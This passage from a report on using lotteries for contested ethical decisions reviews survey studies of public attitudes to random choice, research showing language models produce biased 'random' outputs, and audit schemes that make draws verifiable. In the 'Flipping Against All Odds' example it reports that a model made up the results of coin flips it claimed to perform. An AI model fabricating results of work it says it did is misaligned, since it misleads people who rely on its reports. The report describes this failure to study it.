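Deciding by chance can also discourage compromise, because a group with a 49 percent chance of getting everything it wants has less reason to settle for half. If most people could accept a third hospital rule, such as giving extra weight to years gained except when a patient is in immediate danger, the hospital should consider it before choosing at random between two rules that each disappoint half the public.

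Finally, a lottery may let people avoid responsibility by saying that chance decided, even though someone chose to hold it, set the odds and decided which options to include. In the example of the car with unequal risks, a manufacturer that tossed a coin would be responsible for the additional deaths. Holding a lottery to avoid blame is different from holding one because the claims are equal, but an outsider might not be able to tell why a company held one.

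### What people think of random decisions

*Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* (Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2021) tested whether people would use a lottery when they could choose to harm fewer people. German students earned an average of €8.70 for a tedious task and were then put into groups of four. One member of each group had to cancel either one other person's earnings or two other people's, or let a computer choose between these outcomes with equal probability. People actually lost money in only one of the experiment's two versions.

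The researchers also asked Americans about two imaginary situations. In one, an empty self-driving car had to kill either one pedestrian or two. In the other, an algorithm had to send the only available specialist to one of two COVID-19 patients. One patient was 50 and had a 75 percent chance of survival, and the other was 59 and had an 85 percent chance.

| Situation | People who decided | Chose the random draw |
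|---|---|---|
| Cancel one person's earnings or two people's, hypothetically | 52 | 34.6% |
| The same, with real money | 50 | 46% |
| Car kills one pedestrian or two | 389 | 30.6% |
| Specialist saves one of two different patients | 372 | 51.1% |

In the first three situations, most of the others chose to harm one person instead of two. In the last situation, no outcome was clearly best, because the younger patient might gain more years of life but the older one was more likely to survive. A narrow majority wanted the algorithm to choose at random in that case, which is close to the dispute in this report's hospital example.

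Bodenschatz and colleagues suggest that people randomise more when the consequences are real, but the difference between 34.6 and 46 percent could easily be due to chance, because only about 50 people took part in each version. To check whether people were merely avoiding a decision, the researchers asked 72 other students to judge the morality of each choice. Half gave the most points to the person who had used the random draw. This suggests that many people think randomising is right, though some of the original participants may still have just wanted to avoid choosing.

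In an earlier survey of 330 people, *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?* (Wintersberger, Frison and colleagues, 2017) found that slightly more people said they preferred decisions based on ethical rules, but participants rated random decisions as the most just and morally right. People may think a random choice is fair and still want a machine to have a reason for what it does.

Random decisions were much less popular among car buyers. In the survey by Takaguchi and colleagues, fewer than one in ten British participants chose a car that decided at random. These participants could instead choose a car that saved the greater number, and they were thinking about their own safety, whereas the car in the experiment by Bodenschatz and colleagues was empty.

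Bodenschatz (2025), in *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems*, suggests that randomising could still help sell self-driving cars, because it would give owners some chance of surviving accidents in which a car that minimised deaths would always sacrifice them. More people would die than if cars always minimised deaths. The British survey gives little reason to expect that buyers would want this compromise.

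People may also choose a random draw because it is the only impartial option. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, asked 102 people what a car should do if it had to kill one of two people. The pairs were a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, and a child and an elderly person. Participants could choose whom to kill or pick a third option that ignored these characteristics, which was to choose at random, to alternate or to take no action, depending on the version.

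Across all versions, participants picked the third option 68 percent of the time. They picked it 76 percent of the time when it was inaction, 67 percent when it was a random choice and 61 percent when it was alternation. They were also far more willing to ignore gender (90 percent) than age (41 percent). Participants never saw the three impartial options side by side, so the study doesn't show how many would prefer inaction to a coin toss.

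The studies' results differ so much partly because participants had different alternatives to random choice. Random choice is more popular when the only alternative is to judge one person's life against another's than when people can save two lives instead of one. This suggests that it would get more support for the car that must kill either its passenger or one pedestrian than the 30.6 percent it got in the one-or-two case, though buyers may feel differently when they are the passenger. Neither Bodenschatz and colleagues nor Paulo and colleagues asked how to settle a disagreement that divides the public, so their results don't show whether the losing half would accept a lottery.

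### Whether language models can toss a coin

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that language models have trouble making random choices, even though they choose words using probabilities. When researchers asked a model for a coin flip 200 times, it answered "heads" 85 percent of the time. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 10, it chose 7 97 percent of the time. For numbers from 1 to 100, it chose 42 78 percent of the time, and when they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 about half the time. Models from five other families also chose certain numbers disproportionately often.

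The bias can depend on the language of the request. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that several models tossed a nearly fair coin in one language but strongly favoured one side in another. If a hospital relied on such a model, a patient's chance of getting a bed could depend on the language of the form.

*Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (Van Koevering and Kleinberg, 2024) found that in longer sequences of imaginary coin flips, models switched between heads and tails too often and avoided long runs. People do this too, but the models often did it more. Anyone who knew the last result could therefore guess the next one better than chance.

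Reasoning about the task doesn't necessarily help. In an example from *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), a model had to produce a 1 with 75 percent probability and a 0 otherwise. It proposed flipping a coin three times and answering 0 only if all three were heads, which would happen one time in eight rather than one in four. It then made up the results of the flips. The researchers reduced models' bias with a more structured procedure, in which the model accepts or rejects samples it receives.

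*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) warns against treating models' outputs as valid random samples in decisions where fairness depends on them. In most systems, ordinary random-number software can easily make the draw instead, and the language model can act on the result. A chatbot meant to argue for each side in half of its conversations could work the same way, with software choosing the side before the model writes anything. These failures are therefore a reason not to have a model make the draw, but they aren't an argument against lotteries.

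### Retries and audits

A fair draw is of little use if people can repeat it until they get the result they want. Suppose a chatbot gives each of two opposing answers about assisted dying in half of its conversations. Someone who asks up to five times has a 97 percent chance of hearing the answer they want at least once. The user is then in effect choosing the answer, though this does little harm if they only want arguments. A hospital employee who could secretly repeat a draw twice would raise a favoured patient's chance of getting the bed from 50 to 87.5 percent.

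The usual remedy is to allow one draw per case and keep the result. Saunders suggests something similar for politics, where a defeated group might bring back the same proposal "hoping to get lucky next time". Each decision could stand for a fixed period, which voters would choose when they voted on the proposal, before they knew whether they had won.

Asking again doesn't help the minority if the chatbot follows a maximal lottery, because at 51–49 it gives the same answer every time. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves that drawing more answers from a model trained to follow a maximal lottery does not meet the paper's standard for serving people with different preferences. A chatbot that offers several answers should deliberately make them different.

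Losers also need some way to check that the draw was fair. Bodenschatz and colleagues see this as an advantage of machines over people, since investigators can inspect a program's code and records, whereas someone who tosses a coin in private may cheat. A hospital could make its draws checkable as follows:

1. The hospital chooses a secret number and publishes a digital fingerprint of it. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the number but would expose any later change to it.
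2. When the two rules disagree about a bed, the hospital records the case under the next number in a sequence.
3. An independent body then publishes a new random value.
4. Software combines the secret number, the case number and the public value, using a published formula, to determine which rule applies.
5. The hospital later reveals the secret number, so anyone can check the fingerprint and repeat the calculation.

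Neither the hospital nor the independent body could control the result alone. A car in an emergency cannot wait for a public random number, but its manufacturer could fix a secret number in advance and let investigators repeat the calculation after a crash.

Looking only at the results would be a much weaker check. If a draw meant to be 50-50 actually favoured one side 55 percent of the time, investigators would need about 780 draws for an 80 percent chance of detecting the bias. A busy hospital might eventually reach that number, but a manufacturer whose cars rarely face such accidents might never reach it. Even a perfect audit would show only that the draw followed its stated odds, so the hospital would still have to defend those odds and its decision to leave the choice to chance.
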